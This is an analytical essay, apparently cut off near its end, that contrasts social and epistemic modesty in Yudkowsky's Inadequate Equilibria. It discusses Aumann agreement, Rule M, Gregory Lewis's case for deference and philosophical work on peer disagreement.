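# Social modesty and epistemic modesty in Yudkowsky's Inadequate Equilibria

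## The difference between acting humble and being less confident

*Inadequate Equilibria* is a 2017 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He opens it, in the chapter *Inadequacy and Modesty*, by asking, "When should I think that I may be able to do something unusually well?" His examples include diet bloggers who contradict your doctor, a would-be entrepreneur who wonders whether the good ideas are gone, and an amateur who thinks Japan's central bank is making an expensive mistake. His answer borrows from the economics of efficient markets. Nobody should expect to predict next month's price of a heavily traded stock better than the market does, because many well-paid people compete to correct any error in the price. Most institutions face much weaker pressure, so they can keep missing available improvements, a condition Yudkowsky calls inadequacy.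 Toward the end of the book he attacks a rival outlook, "modesty", whose adherents suspect that anyone who seems to have outdone the experts has fooled himself.

"Modest" can describe how someone behaves or how they estimate, and the two are easy to confuse. A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. It can also be expressed as betting odds, so someone who thinks 9:1 against is fair odds for a horse gives it a one in ten chance of winning. Someone taking the inside view of a new company judges it from its details, such as the product and the founders, while someone taking the outside view asks how similar companies usually turn out.

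"Outside view" originally meant reference class forecasting, which is picking a set of similar past cases and starting from their success rate. In a reference entry on humility for the discussion site LessWrong, Bensinger and brook relay Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 complaint that people now use the phrase for almost anything, including trend extrapolation, deference to crowds and a general distrust of weird ideas. They also object to talk of "the" outside view, since most cases belong to several reference classes and someone has to choose among them.

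### Where the distinction comes from

Yudkowsky worked out the behavioural side first, in the 2006 essay *The Proper Use of Humility*. One student in the essay double-checks his exam answers. Another doesn't check at all, reasoning that no amount of checking could make him certain. When someone suggests he study harder, he says it wouldn't work because he isn't one of the smart kids. Yudkowsky calls this reply "social modesty, not humility". The student is talking about his rank among other people, and he still hands in an unchecked exam.

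The essay's good example is an engineer who is quite sure a machine won't fail but builds in fail-safes anyway. Her confidence has hardly changed, and she hasn't asked anyone's opinion. She adds the fail-safes because engineers as sure as she is have sometimes been wrong, and a disaster would be far worse than the trouble of adding them. She is humble in Yudkowsky's sense because she avoids overconfidence by taking specific steps against her own likely errors. Yudkowsky calls admitting you might be wrong and then changing nothing "boasting of your modesty". His test for humility is whether you would still do the same thing alone in a spacesuit, light years from Earth, with no one watching. You would still check your calculations, but you would have no reason to announce that you are a lowly sort of person.

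So the 2006 contrast is between a social posture and a precaution. Lowering your credence because other people disagree with you is a further thing, and it becomes the target only in the book. In its seventh chapter Yudkowsky separates "humility", the virtue of avoiding overconfidence, from "modest epistemology", his name for a family of doctrines. Bensinger and brook spell out what the doctrines add to the plain observation that people make mistakes:

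- You should lean heavily on outside views and try to avoid inside views.
- You should trust average opinion, or the average of authoritative-sounding sources, over your own, including your own opinion about which authorities are any good.
- You should worry much more about overconfidence than about underconfidence.

These doctrines recommend epistemic modesty as a default. Epistemic modesty means moving your credence towards other people's because they disagree with you. Deference is closely related, and means wholly or partly adopting the view of people you judge at least as reliable as yourself. Philosophers call someone your epistemic peer if they are about as well informed as you are and about as good at judging the question.

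Yudkowsky never formally defines social and epistemic modesty as a pair, and LessWrong usage tends to merge them. Bensinger and brook describe "modesty" as the bad habit of letting a wish not to look arrogant rule both behaviour and beliefs. This definition assumes a motive that modest people may not have. The software developer Hal Finney, whom Yudkowsky quotes in the opening chapter, gave a different reason when he proposed following majority opinion on most issues. He thought the average opinion of humanity was less biased than his own. He may have been wrong, but showing that takes an argument about accuracy.

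### Four combinations

If conduct and credence are separate, all four pairings should turn up in real people, and they do.

- Bold conduct, unlowered credence. Yudkowsky imagines an economist asking whether he really thinks he knows better than the Bank of Japan. He answers "Yep." (He then adds that he is relying on economics bloggers whom he judged to know better, so even this case contains some deference.)
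- Bold conduct, lowered credence. A founder looks up how often startups fail, cuts her estimate to match, and quits her job to start one anyway. Jeff Bezos comes close: according to The Learning Leader Show, a podcast, he left Wall Street for Amazon while giving the idea about a 30% chance.
- Humble conduct, unlowered credence. Benjamin Franklin noticed that people resisted him when he used words like "certainly", and trained himself to say "I think" instead. Julia Galef, who tells the story in an article carried by NBC Bay Area, files it under low certainty. But the motive she reports is about persuading people, and nothing in the story suggests that Franklin's opinions budged.
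- Humble conduct, lowered credence. A follower of Finney's rule doubts some medical guideline, learns that most doctors accept it, comes round to their view and keeps quiet about having doubted it.

Humility in Yudkowsky's sense cuts across all of these. Any of the four people might or might not check their work.

### A quarrel about fan fiction

The most detailed case is a fictional dialogue in *Hero Licensing*, a supplement to the book (Yudkowsky, 2017). Yudkowsky is in a park in 2010, typing the beginning of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which later became very popular fan fiction. Pat Modesto, who knows the fan fiction community well, sees the screen and starts asking questions. A masked stranger, evidently Yudkowsky from 2014, listens in.

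At first, the character Eliezer is socially modest. He covers the screen and describes the story as off-hours writing that might teach him why his serious book is going so slowly. The stranger laughs at how carefully he avoids saying what he really hopes for. Eliezer's reason isn't purely about manners, since he's unsure he can succeed and doesn't want to overpromise. The stranger then describes a future in which the story is the most reviewed of more than 500,000 Harry Potter works on its site, with at least 15 million page views, and asks how likely a result at least that good is. Eliezer says about 10%, while Pat says 0.1% and thinks that is generous.

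Eliezer gets his 10% estimate by considering bets on his success. He would happily stake $1 on success against someone else's $20, which makes sense only if he thinks the chance is above 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. He would start to get nervous about risking $4 to win $1 by betting against himself, a bet that breaks even if the chance of success is 20%. He then takes the geometric mean of the two odds, 20:1 and 4:1, which is √(20 × 4) ≈ 8.9, or roughly 9:1 against success. That gives 10%, whereas the ordinary average of the odds, 12:1, would have given just under 8%. He admits that the two limits come from intuition, trained by some practice at betting and at checking his estimates.

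Pat estimates Eliezer's odds by counting competitors. Of 500,000 works, Pat says 90% are bad and 90% of the rest are uninspired, which leaves 5,000 serious ones. Pat grants that Eliezer can reach the top tenth of those, which makes him one of 500. Other sites have fewer stories but better ones, so Pat lowers the odds to about 1 in 1,000.

The gap is a factor of 100, and most of it comes from Pat's last steps, where Pat gives every remaining contender an equal chance. That would be right if there were a thousand stories about as good as the one Eliezer has in mind. Eliezer has read some of the leading stories and thinks there aren't, though he can't show Pat a book he hasn't written. Pat answers that cranks also have reasons they can't communicate, and that valid evidence should be communicable. Even perfect courtesy on both sides wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because it is about probability.

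Pat also asks Eliezer what has to go right and multiplies the probabilities: 80% for keeping up enthusiasm, 50% for writing fast enough, 25% for getting the imagined story onto the page, and 50% for learning quickly. The product is 5%, before accounting for how readers react. Eliezer objects that the factors depend on one another, that the project could succeed without all of them, and that anyone can lower such a product by listing more factors. He could have added that 5% is fifty times Pat's own figure of 0.1%. To get back to that figure, Pat would need to give a well-executed story only a 2% chance of finding its audience.

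Other questions of Pat's are about standing. Can Eliezer name a single fan fiction award? Has he consulted any of the top authors? On learning that Eliezer hasn't read books four through six of the original series, Pat admits to feeling indignant on behalf of J. K. Rowling and the best fan authors. Eliezer calls this "demanding to see my hero license", i.e. asking for proof that he already has the status to attempt the thing. (The book's name for the underlying impulse, to put down people who claim more standing than they are thought to have, is status regulation.)

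Some of these facts matter both socially and as evidence. Never having written fan fiction is a breach of etiquette, but it is also evidence about how good the story will be. One way to separate the two is to apply the spacesuit test to Pat and ask whether a fact would change his estimate if the author were anonymous and no one's rank were at stake. The unread books would change it a little, since an author who works from a wiki will make mistakes that annoy fans, but nowhere near by a factor of 100. If Eliezer had read every volume and asked the leading authors for their blessing, Pat would not have been indignant, but most of the gap between their estimates would have remained.

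The story succeeded, and Eliezer's estimate made that a hundred times more likely than Pat's did. But the success supports Eliezer's estimate less than it seems to, because Yudkowsky wrote both parts, mostly in 2014, about a project he already knew had worked. The stranger also concedes that the Eliezer of 2010 would not have thought of the outcome in those terms beforehand. The dialogue is better evidence of where the two sides in such arguments disagree than of who was well calibrated.

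### What social modesty is good for

In the 2006 essay, Yudkowsky complains that people use social modesty in place of checking their work. It is still a good way to get along with others. People on a team tend to see their own part in a success more clearly than anyone else's, so even sincere claims of credit can add up to well over 100%, and a habit of claiming less than you think you deserve prevents a lot of quarrels. Modest conduct also invites criticism. Few people want to correct a colleague who acts like the most important person in the room, so a manager who plays down her rank will hear about more of her mistakes. Her social modesty then improves her credences, because it gets her evidence she would otherwise have missed.

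In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modesty and Humility* (2018), Nicolas Bommarito writes that Hume thought modesty in the young kept "their ears open to instruction", and noted that it also flatters the listener. Franklin added humility to his list of virtues only after a Quaker friend told him he was often overbearing in conversation.

Philosophers disagree about whether modesty requires a false belief about oneself. Julia Driver argues that it does, because modest people underrate themselves. Owen Flanagan argues that they only have to avoid overrating themselves. Michael Ridge takes modesty to mean not stressing one's merits, for the right reasons, so someone can know exactly how good she is and still be modest. Ridge's account seems to fit the manager above best, because she needs her staff to speak up but doesn't need to forget that she is good at her job.

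### Whether the two stay apart in practice

Keeping a private credence of 10% behind a modest manner is harder than it sounds, because actions also reveal confidence. As the stranger points out in *Hero Licensing*, just starting an ambitious project shows onlookers that you think its chances are more than tiny. Habits of speech may also affect how you think. Eliezer complains that answering Pat's objections trains him to think about himself when he should be thinking about the book, and makes his decisions harder to reverse later. This is one person's introspection, but it is plausible. Listeners also can't tell a polite "I might be wrong" from a sincere one. One remedy is to report two numbers, a credence by your own lights (what your own reading of the evidence suggests) and an all-things-considered credence that also counts other people's opinions.

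The word "confident" adds to the confusion because it has two meanings. A post on Econlib credits the economist Robin Hanson with observing that it can refer to assigning a high probability or to status, and uses this to explain why confident people so often refuse to bet. Galef draws nearly the same line between epistemic confidence (how sure you are) and social confidence (whether you act as though you deserve a hearing). But her epistemic confidence is a level of certainty, while epistemic modesty is a response to disagreement, so Bezos could arrive at 30% without deferring to anybody.

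Galef argues that listeners care mostly about social confidence. She cites a 2012 study in which researchers filmed students working in small groups and asked others to rate them. Taking part and seeming relaxed made a student look competent, while stated certainty about the answers hardly mattered. If this holds generally, people can admit they have low confidence in a claim without seeming much less competent.

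In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (2019), Tenney, Meikle and colleagues had 444 people choose a partner for a guessing task with money at stake. Some read a statement from each candidate, one claiming to have beaten the vast majority in a practice round and the other expecting to have scored below average. The rest watched short videos in which the candidates talked only about their backgrounds, one sprawling and speaking firmly, the other hunched and quiet. At first, 68% of those who read statements and 69% of those who watched videos chose the confident candidate. So stated certainty did matter when listeners had little else to go on. After learning that both candidates had scored below average, 60% of those who had read statements chose the cautious candidate, but 67% of those who had watched videos still chose the confident one. A repeat with 201 people and a different task gave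 similar results.

Tenney and colleagues attribute the difference to plausible deniability, since a man who only leaned back in his chair never claimed anything that could turn out false. When they tied the confident manner clearly to a checkable claim, the protection disappeared. But in their averages, about two thirds of the difference between the two versions comes from the cautious candidate. On a six-point scale of desirability, the confident candidate fell a long way in both versions, from 4.39 to 2.80 with statements and from 4.12 to 2.82 on video. The cautious candidate fell from 3.07 to 2.45 on video, but stayed at 3.19 in the other version, where his written statement that he probably did badly turned out to be right.

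All this concerns strangers judging one another over a few minutes, with the answer revealed soon afterwards. In politics the answer may come late or never, and *Leadership & overconfidence* (Moore and Bazerman, 2023) describes a confidence "arms race" in which each candidate has reason to display more certainty than the last. Someone who states a modest credence there can lose support early and never get credit for having been right.

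## Yudkowsky's case against epistemic modesty

The sixth chapter of *Inadequate Equilibria* starts from a theorem that seems to favour modesty. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior and update it correctly, they cannot have common knowledge that they give different probabilities to the same claim. A prior is the set of probabilities someone starts from before getting any private information. Common knowledge means that both people know a fact, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on.

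In Aumann's example, two people start out treating every possible weighting of a coin as equally likely. Each tosses it once in private. The one who sees heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the one who sees tails puts it at 1/3. Once they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

The proof starts with the set of all situations that are still possible given the two people's common knowledge. In each situation, the first person's information gives the claim probability p, so p is also its probability across the whole set. The same reasoning gives q for the second person. But the claim has only one probability across the set, so p = q.

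### Agreement as a by-product

Real people don't meet these assumptions, but *Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson 2004) argues that the result survives under more realistic ones. In its example, John and Mary each glimpse a car speeding away and disagree about its age. The result holds even if they don't know each other's exact estimates, as long as it is common knowledge that John thinks the car is at least as old as Mary does. They don't need to be certain that they heard each other correctly, since a small chance of a mix-up justifies only a small difference. They can even have many biases, provided each has a rational core that treats first impressions as data to correct, much as a sensible chief executive treats reports from unreliable staff.

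The common prior assumption does matter. If Mary and John each start out convinced, without evidence, that they reason better than the other, they can disagree forever. Cowen and Hanson think such self-favouring beliefs explain most real disagreement. They call this disagreement dishonest because people criticise the same kind of belief in everyone else.

Aumann was more cautious, noting that people who respect each other still disagree heartily and suggesting that each may suspect the other of systematic bias. Lederman (2015), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identifies four assumptions that Aumann uses in his proof but omits from his statement of the theorem.

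Yudkowsky accepts Aumann's agreement theorem and its extensions. He says that if you and a trusted peer still disagree after fully understanding each other, at least one of you is making a mistake. But he doesn't think you fix the mistake by moving towards each other. Aumann's reasoners each try to work out what is true, counting the other's opinion as part of the evidence, and they come to agree without aiming to.

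In an example from Hal Finney, two people agree on an estimate far from the average of their initial ones. Someone flips two coins, one fair and the other known to land heads 60% of the time. You see only the biased coin, another person sees only the fair one, and each of you estimates the chance that both are heads. You see heads and say 50%, and the other person also sees heads and says 60%. After hearing each other's estimates, you both move to 100% rather than the average of 55%, because either of you would have said zero if you had seen tails.

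In an earlier essay, Yudkowsky concedes that averaging estimates improves a group's accuracy. Suppose he gives natural selection a 99% probability and a creationist gives it 1%. A common scoring rule squares each estimate's distance from the truth, so lower scores are better. If natural selection is true, he scores 0.0001 and the creationist about 0.98, for an average of 0.49. If both moved to 50%, each would score 0.25. The average would nearly halve, but Yudkowsky's own score would be 2,500 times worse. He sees agreeing to this as a kindness to the creationist that doesn't help anyone who only wants to know whether natural selection is true.

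### Rule M

The obvious reply is that the creationist also thinks he would lose from the deal. After Yudkowsky had defended disagreeing with mainstream experts, someone once raised this objection by asking him, "But then what do you say to the Republican?" He thinks this worry is central to modest epistemology and that nobody has stated it precisely, so he tries to, and calls the result Rule M.

Under Rule M, you judge your reliability only by that of the broad class of people who think they reason well. One member of the class trusts the Bible, another trusts the words of Muhammad, and a third trusts Bayes's rule, the formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. Nearly all of them believe they are unlike the rest, but each must ignore that difference and take the average error rate of the whole class as his own.

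Yudkowsky objects that Rule M discards evidence. He cites the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that someone who knows A, B and C shouldn't ignore B just because he dislikes the conclusion it supports. Suppose people who trust their own reasoning get some kind of question right 60% of the time, while those among them who have tracked their past predictions get it right 80% of the time. If you know you belong to the smaller group, you should estimate your chance of being right at 80%, but Rule M would limit your estimate to 60%.

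But you have to be right about belonging to the smaller group, and people often aren't. Yudkowsky answers that any verbal rule can be misused. He thinks Flon's law, a programmers' saying that nobody will ever invent a language in which it is hard to write bad code, also applies to advice about reasoning. A crackpot can ignore Rule M, so the rule instead hinders people who were trying to be careful.

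Yudkowsky's alternative is to study your own brain as you would study anyone else's. He recommends spending most of your time on the question itself, some on how reliable you and the authorities are, and very little on how well you judge reliability. The blog post *Epistemic modesty* (2017) describes the regress that follows if this questioning never stops, in which someone keeps discounting his own reasoning, including the reasoning behind each discount, until he believes very little. As one way out, the post considers a method of reasoning that can sensibly give a small probability to its own systematic failure. Yudkowsky stops at the third level because he thinks nothing new happens after it.

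### Where the rule leads

Yudkowsky then tries to show that modesty, taken seriously, has absurd results. An acquaintance had proposed that people think of their brains as receivers handed out at random, with opinions as the signals, so that nobody can assume his own receiver is better than average. Yudkowsky asked the acquaintance why he didn't believe in God, since most people do. "No," the acquaintance replied. "Just no." But in rejecting the majority view about God, he is using his own judgement about when to overrule a majority. He could count only members of the US National Academy of Sciences, who are mostly unbelievers, but then a believer could count only priests.

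In the next case, Rule M requires a superintelligent machine to conclude that it is probably a psychiatric patient, because most of the beings who have ever believed themselves far more intelligent than any human were psychiatric patients. The machine remembers engineers building it, but a patient may remember God choosing him, and both will insist that their own case is different.

Yudkowsky's last case is about whether you are awake now. People who are dreaming usually think they are awake. He supposes that when people think they are awake, they are right 67% of the time, so under Rule M you should be only 67% sure that you are awake. (The figure seems to come from sleeping eight hours a day, and people dream for less time than that, but the conclusion would be nearly as odd at 90%.) He argues that an awake person has evidence of being awake and can use it, even though a dreamer would misuse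 the same reasoning.

One reader of the chapter objected that real advocates of modesty recommend it only for certain people on certain questions, so they can consistently exempt the question of God. The objection is sound, but someone then has to decide which questions call for modesty, and this is the judgement Yudkowsky wants people to exercise.

When Yudkowsky raised similar cases in the earlier essay, Hanson asked the more probing question of how to identify situations in which one side really is obviously right. The impression of being in one is a poor guide, and people are far too quick to think they are. A superintelligence could settle the matter by doing things in front of witnesses that no patient can do. Someone who believes he has out-reasoned a field of experts often can't yet offer a comparable demonstration.

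### Whether anyone holds Rule M

Cowen and Hanson allow some opinions to count for more than others. If Mary has perfect eyesight and John is nearsighted, she may give her own glimpse of the car more weight, provided that John gives hers more weight too. Experience, education and IQ can count in the same way. They forbid favouring an opinion merely because it is your own. A person who knows Bayes's rule may count that in his own favour if he would count it equally in a rival's, so the cases of the machine and the dreamer don't count against their position.

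Cowen and Hanson doubt that people can apply this standard fairly to themselves. Suppose one academic in ten thousand were an honest truth-seeker who understood the theory of disagreement. If two million academics each had a thousand long conversations with random colleagues, about ten pairs of these truth-seekers should have met, recognised each other and stopped having self-favouring disagreements. Leaving aside cults and fans, Cowen and Hanson know of no such pair. They suggest looking for signs of self-deception, such as self-interest, strong emotion or an inability to state your arguments, and disagreeing only with people who show more of them than you do. They admit that a self-deceiver could pick whichever signs suited him.

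This is much closer to Yudkowsky's advice than Rule M is, because he also wants people to judge their own failures by the same standard as other people's. The remaining dispute is about how often people who try to do this will wrongly decide in their own favour, and neither side measures that.

Philosophers have a related debate about whether you must trust your own standards. In *Should Agents Be Immodest?*, Daoust calls people immodest if they consider their own standards among the best available for reaching the truth. Many philosophers think rationality requires immodesty, because relying on standards you doubt seems incoherent. Daoust argues that modesty is still permissible in some groups whose members have limited abilities and work together, such as juries.

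### When Yudkowsky does defer

Yudkowsky expects a physicist to know more about photons than he does, so he needs no special rule to take the physicist's word. He found it harder to settle a disagreement with his colleague Anna Salamon, who later headed the Center for Applied Rationality, a group that runs workshops on reasoning. They wanted to teach people to ignore sunk costs, meaning time and money that nobody can get back. Yudkowsky wanted to write a careful script for the leaders of local LessWrong meetups. Salamon thought they should find volunteers, improvise a session and see what happened. He explained that he already expected an improvised session to fail, so watching it fail wouldn't teach him much. She understood this and still disagreed. They spent a couple of months on the script, but it failed when an experienced meetup leader tried it.

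He took a fairly narrow lesson from this. The two had often disagreed before, and he hadn't kept count of who was right. But this time Salamon had heard his reasons and rejected them, and he had wrongly judged that he was still more likely to be right. He concluded that he was no better than she was at telling which of them was thinking more clearly. He thinks something like Cowen and Hanson's result applies to real people when this is true, and he now hesitates to disagree with Salamon once she has heard him out. He treats the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly, but not everyone, since he thinks the world would look very different if the average person reasoned as well as those two.

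Yudkowsky adds that modest epistemology wouldn't have helped him, because two people who disagree have no majority, the question had no academic mainstream, and an outsider comparing track records would have backed him over Salamon. This is a fair objection to deferring to majorities and credentials. But if he had treated Salamon as an epistemic peer, he would have moved about halfway to her view, and might have tried one improvised session before spending months on a script. A single failure is also weak evidence about whose judgement to trust in future.

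### Why modesty appeals to people

Yudkowsky waits until the seventh chapter to discuss the psychology behind modesty, because he thinks it is bad form to explain why people hold a view before arguing that it is wrong. He attributes modesty's appeal mostly to two emotions.

One source of epistemic modesty, according to Yudkowsky, is anxious underconfidence, a fear of failing that is out of proportion to the consequences. Someone who hoped to found a company told him they had programmed in all their previous jobs but would need about three months of practice before trying anything like a Google interview. Yudkowsky suggested trying one interview first. Someone else liked physics but was training as a nurse because they were sure they could succeed at nursing. He says the telltale sign is that people don't test their gloomy predictions about themselves, even when testing them would be easy.

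The other is status regulation, the impulse behind Pat Modesto's indignation in the fan fiction dialogue. Yudkowsky thinks many people feel an urge to slap others down immediately, and that even planning to do something important can set it off. He says he doesn't feel this urge himself, and compares himself to an asexual person hearing about sexual desire. Because status is scarce, he expects the slapdowns to be hard to argue with. "Who are you to know better than the experts?" works well because you can't answer it by discussing the subject itself.

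A social rule can feel like a rule of evidence because following it is easy to mistake for being cautious about the truth. Others will forgive you for failing if you stick to projects that people like you usually manage, and they won't think you are overstepping if you repeat only what the authorities accept.

As evidence, Yudkowsky observes that people heatedly accuse the ambitious of overconfidence but rarely accuse anyone of underconfidence for failing to live up to a good track record, though the two errors are equally bad for accuracy. He also notices that people who worry about crackpots seem to be guarding something from theft, even though a crackpot is just another person with a mistaken estimate.

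Yudkowsky warns that none of this refutes modesty, because a view can appeal to bad motives and still be true. He says he felt uncomfortable after wondering whether a friend trusted Japan's central bank because of the bank's status. He thinks they should bet against each other instead, and says the friend later won hundreds of dollars from him that way.

### Whether the diagnosis is right

The diagnosis rests on Yudkowsky's impressions of people he has met and argued with. A simpler explanation for the shortage of complaints about underconfidence is that overconfidence is more common. One reader pointed out that if half of people are 90% sure of something and the other half are 90% sure of the opposite, on average they are right only half the time. The same reader argued that founders and job candidates gain by seeming sure of themselves. The reader also admitted to believing in strong modesty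 but said they couldn't live by it consistently, because every personal incentive ran the other way.

Research on self-assessment gives this some support. Cowen and Hanson cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague, and another in which almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field. They think such beliefs are useful, since a salesman who believes in his product sells more. They also observe that people often feel more shame about agreeing too easily than about disagreeing, which is hard to reconcile with a general urge to punish dissent. The initial preference for confident candidates in the experiments by Tenney and colleagues is similar evidence.

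None of this tests status regulation directly. Tenney's candidates were strangers with no established rank, while Yudkowsky is talking about people who act more confident than others think their rank warrants. People in the same office could easily admire confidence in a new director and resent it in an intern.

Status can also be evidence that someone is right. A surgeon's standing depends partly on exams and years of operations, so a patient has reason to trust her judgment over a confident cousin's. Some apparent slapdowns are also ordinary estimates of the odds of success. One LessWrong reader disliked seeing people admired in advance for feats they would probably fail at, but would have thought the plans just as hopeless if nobody had announced them.

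Rob Bensinger, defending Yudkowsky, replied that biases differ between groups. Yudkowsky agrees that commenters on the internet are often overconfident, but says that about 90% of the advice he gives in person about confidence is to be less underconfident. Bensinger points to Dunning and Kruger's original experiment, in which the worst performers greatly overrated themselves and the best underrated themselves. A warning against overconfidence could help one audience and harm another, especially since people who correct for a bias often overshoot. This seems right, but people who seek out career advice are probably more hesitant than most, so Yudkowsky's 90% figure is a poor guide to how common underconfidence is, even in the communities he has in mind.

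One of those communities is effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. A commenter on *Why defensive writing is bad for community epistemics*, a post on the movement's forum, described an "arms race of humble writing" there, in which ideas look worse if their authors don't sound humble. Moore and Bazerman describe the reverse in politics, an arms race of confidence. The comment is one person's impression, and it describes a reward for social modesty, not epistemic modesty.

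In the book's conclusion, *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, Yudkowsky calls both modesty and immodesty bad heuristics, because people who use either are liable to overcorrect. He recommends betting on everything you will be able to check, even if only with one other person. That is good practice for questions with quick answers, but many ideas are expensive to test. In a long reply beneath the chapter, a reader complains that Yudkowsky never estimates what share of good-looking ideas are actually good. Yudkowsky explains why society might fail to use a good idea, but you need to know how likely an unused idea is to be good. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 good-looking ideas work, and society has adopted half of those and none of the others. Then only 5 of the 995 unused ideas work, or about one in 200. The same reader suggests that a venture capitalist could still profit by backing many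 such attempts, since one big success can pay for all the failures, while the typical person who tries just one loses money.

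## The case for deference and the dispute over the book's examples

Hal Finney supports his proposal to follow majority opinion with a statistical argument in *Philosophical Majoritarianism*, an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias. He pictures opinions on some question as a bell curve, with the truth some way from the peak. The only people who lose by switching to the average opinion are those whose own opinions are closer to the truth. They all sit on one side of the peak, so they make up less than half the population.

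The benefit of deferring to the average opinion depends on how far that average is from the truth, relative to the spread of opinions. If the average is off by half a standard deviation, about 34% of people do better by keeping their own opinion. If it is off by a tenth of a standard deviation, only about 8% do. Deference therefore works best where people disagree widely and their biases cancel out.

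The bell shape matters, though. Suppose a tree is 10 metres tall, and nine people guess 10 while a tenth guesses 110. The average is 20, so nine of the ten would do worse by adopting it. The geometric mean is about 12.7, which is much closer to the true height. *Challenges of Majoritarianism*, a reply on the same blog, lists the choice between the two kinds of average as one of the problems for Finney's doctrine.

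Most people also reject majoritarianism, so a majoritarian seems obliged to reject it too. Finney answers that people follow the crowd more than they admit. He adds that overconfidence can't explain his dissent here, since he is arguing that he should trust his own judgment less. But people can be overconfident about their own clever theories, even theories in favor of humility.

### Lewis's oak tree

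Gregory Lewis, who works on catastrophic biological risks, published *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty* in 2017, a few weeks before Yudkowsky's book came out. He defers to peers and experts rather than to humanity at large, as Finney does. His central claim is that you should give your own conviction no more weight than that of any one epistemic peer.

In Lewis's main example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have told each other everything they noticed about a particular tree. Adam still thinks there is an 80% chance that it's an oak, while Beatrice thinks the chance is 40%. Oliver hasn't seen the tree and has no reason to favour either of them, so he says 60%. Under the squared scoring rule, Oliver's score beats the average of theirs by 0.04 whether or not the tree is an oak. Neither Adam nor Beatrice has reason to expect to be more accurate than the other, so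 Lewis thinks both should say 60% as well.

Adam might object that moving to 60% ignores what he knows about the leaves. Lewis replies that Adam already used the leaves to arrive at 80%, and would count them twice if he used them again to adjust the average. The example depends on Adam and Beatrice being peers, whereas Yudkowsky refused to average with a creationist because he had reasons to think he was the more reliable one.

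If people's errors are independent, the average of ten peers' estimates has about a third of the typical individual's error, and the average of a hundred has a tenth. Experts who learned from the same textbooks won't do this well, because their errors are less independent. Lewis compares an amateur's brain to a sundial and a real expert's to an atomic clock, so someone who can read the clock learns almost nothing more from the sundial. His rule of thumb is to believe what the relevant experts agree on, and to have little confidence in any answer if they disagree.

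Anyone who wants to overrule the experts has to explain why he would do better. Showing that economists have ideological biases isn't enough, because amateur economists have them too. Drug companies want evidence that sells drugs, but such evidence is easier to get when the drug works. Someone with a new argument can show it to experts and see whether they change their minds. Lewis credits Pablo Stafforini with a way to turn this into a bet, in which a contrarian and a sceptic hire an expert to read the argument, and whoever wrongly predicted the expert's reaction pays the fee.

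Yudkowsky had asked an epistemically modest acquaintance why he didn't believe in God. Lewis, considering a similar question, puts the probability that God exists at about 10%. He discounts the billions of believers because they didn't form their views independently, and the philosophers of religion because believers are more likely to enter that field. But he can't go much lower while some very able thinkers believe. His position is consistent, but deciding how much to discount each group requires a good deal of the private judgement that modesty was supposed to replace.

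Some experimental evidence supports the view that people defer too little. In *Social Information Use and Social Information Waste*, Morin, Jacquet and colleagues (2021) reviewed experiments on five kinds of task. People gave too little weight to information from others in 45 studies and too much in only four.

### What philosophers say about peers

Adam Elga defends a similar position, the equal weight view, in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). Suppose you and a friend judge the finishes of many close horse races, and whenever you disagree you favour your own verdict. After enough disagreements you would conclude that you are the better judge, without having checked any results. Elga thinks that conclusion would be absurd, and concludes that you shouldn't favour your own verdict.

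David Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007) uses the example of splitting a restaurant bill. You work out that each person owes $43, and a friend who is just as good at arithmetic gets $45. You should become much less sure of your answer. But if she says $450, more than the whole bill, you can reasonably conclude that she made the mistake.

Some of Lewis's readers wanted to extend this second verdict to harder questions and stop treating people as peers when they get an important argument wrong. Lewis refuses, because a crank who thinks there are no more real numbers than whole numbers could use the same reasoning to dismiss every mathematician. Elga is more permissive about complicated moral questions. Two people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related matters, so neither may have counted the other as a peer to begin with.

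Thomas Kelly objects to equal weight in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010). Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.2. You say 0.2, and your peer misreads the evidence and says 0.8. Equal weight requires both of you to move to 0.5, even though you read the evidence correctly. Kelly agrees that your peer's opinion should move you somewhat, but he thinks the original evidence should still count. Yudkowsky's argument about being awake is similar. But your peer also thinks he read the evidence correctly. In the case of the oak, neither Adam nor Beatrice can tell who is in the better position.

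Lewis concedes that views like his are in the minority among philosophers, which is awkward for someone who recommends deferring to experts. He exempts the question of modesty itself from deference, and calls this exemption inelegant.

### Two credences

If everyone deferred, nobody would find out when the experts were wrong. Lewis's solution is to keep two probabilities. Adam can say that the probability of an oak is 0.8 by his own lights and 0.6 all things considered. Finney (2008) had already seen the need for this distinction in *Naming beliefs*, which discusses Rolf Nelson's complaint that there was no good name for what you would believe if other people's disagreement hadn't persuaded you.

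Lewis thinks people should usually publish the first number, because reporting the second leads to double counting. Suppose Beatrice hears Adam's estimate of 0.8, moves from 0.4 to 0.6, and announces only the 0.6. Charlie, whose own estimate is 0.4, then averages all three. He should get (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.4)/3, or about 0.53, but he gets (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4)/3, or 0.60, because half the weight in Beatrice's number comes from Adam's estimate, which Charlie has already counted.

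This advice is the reverse of social modesty, in which a person softens what he says, whatever he believes. Lewis's ideal contributor argues openly that the experts are wrong but relies on their view when he has to make a decision. Lewis's example is the economist Scott Sumner, who argues for his own theory of monetary policy but says that if he were dictator he should implement the consensus policy. Sumner sees no objective reason to favour his view over that of Paul Krugman, a rival economist.

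Actions can also cause double counting. One commenter on Lewis's essay observed that donors treat other people's donations as signs of what those people believe, so a private decision to follow the consensus can look like fresh support for it.

### Reading competence from incentives

In an exchange with Rob Bensinger, Lewis reduced the dispute to two claims he thinks Yudkowsky needs. The first is that expert fields fail fairly often in ways a sensible outsider could improve on. The second is that the outsider can reliably tell when this has happened. If only the first is true, the outsider knows that some experts are wrong but not which ones.

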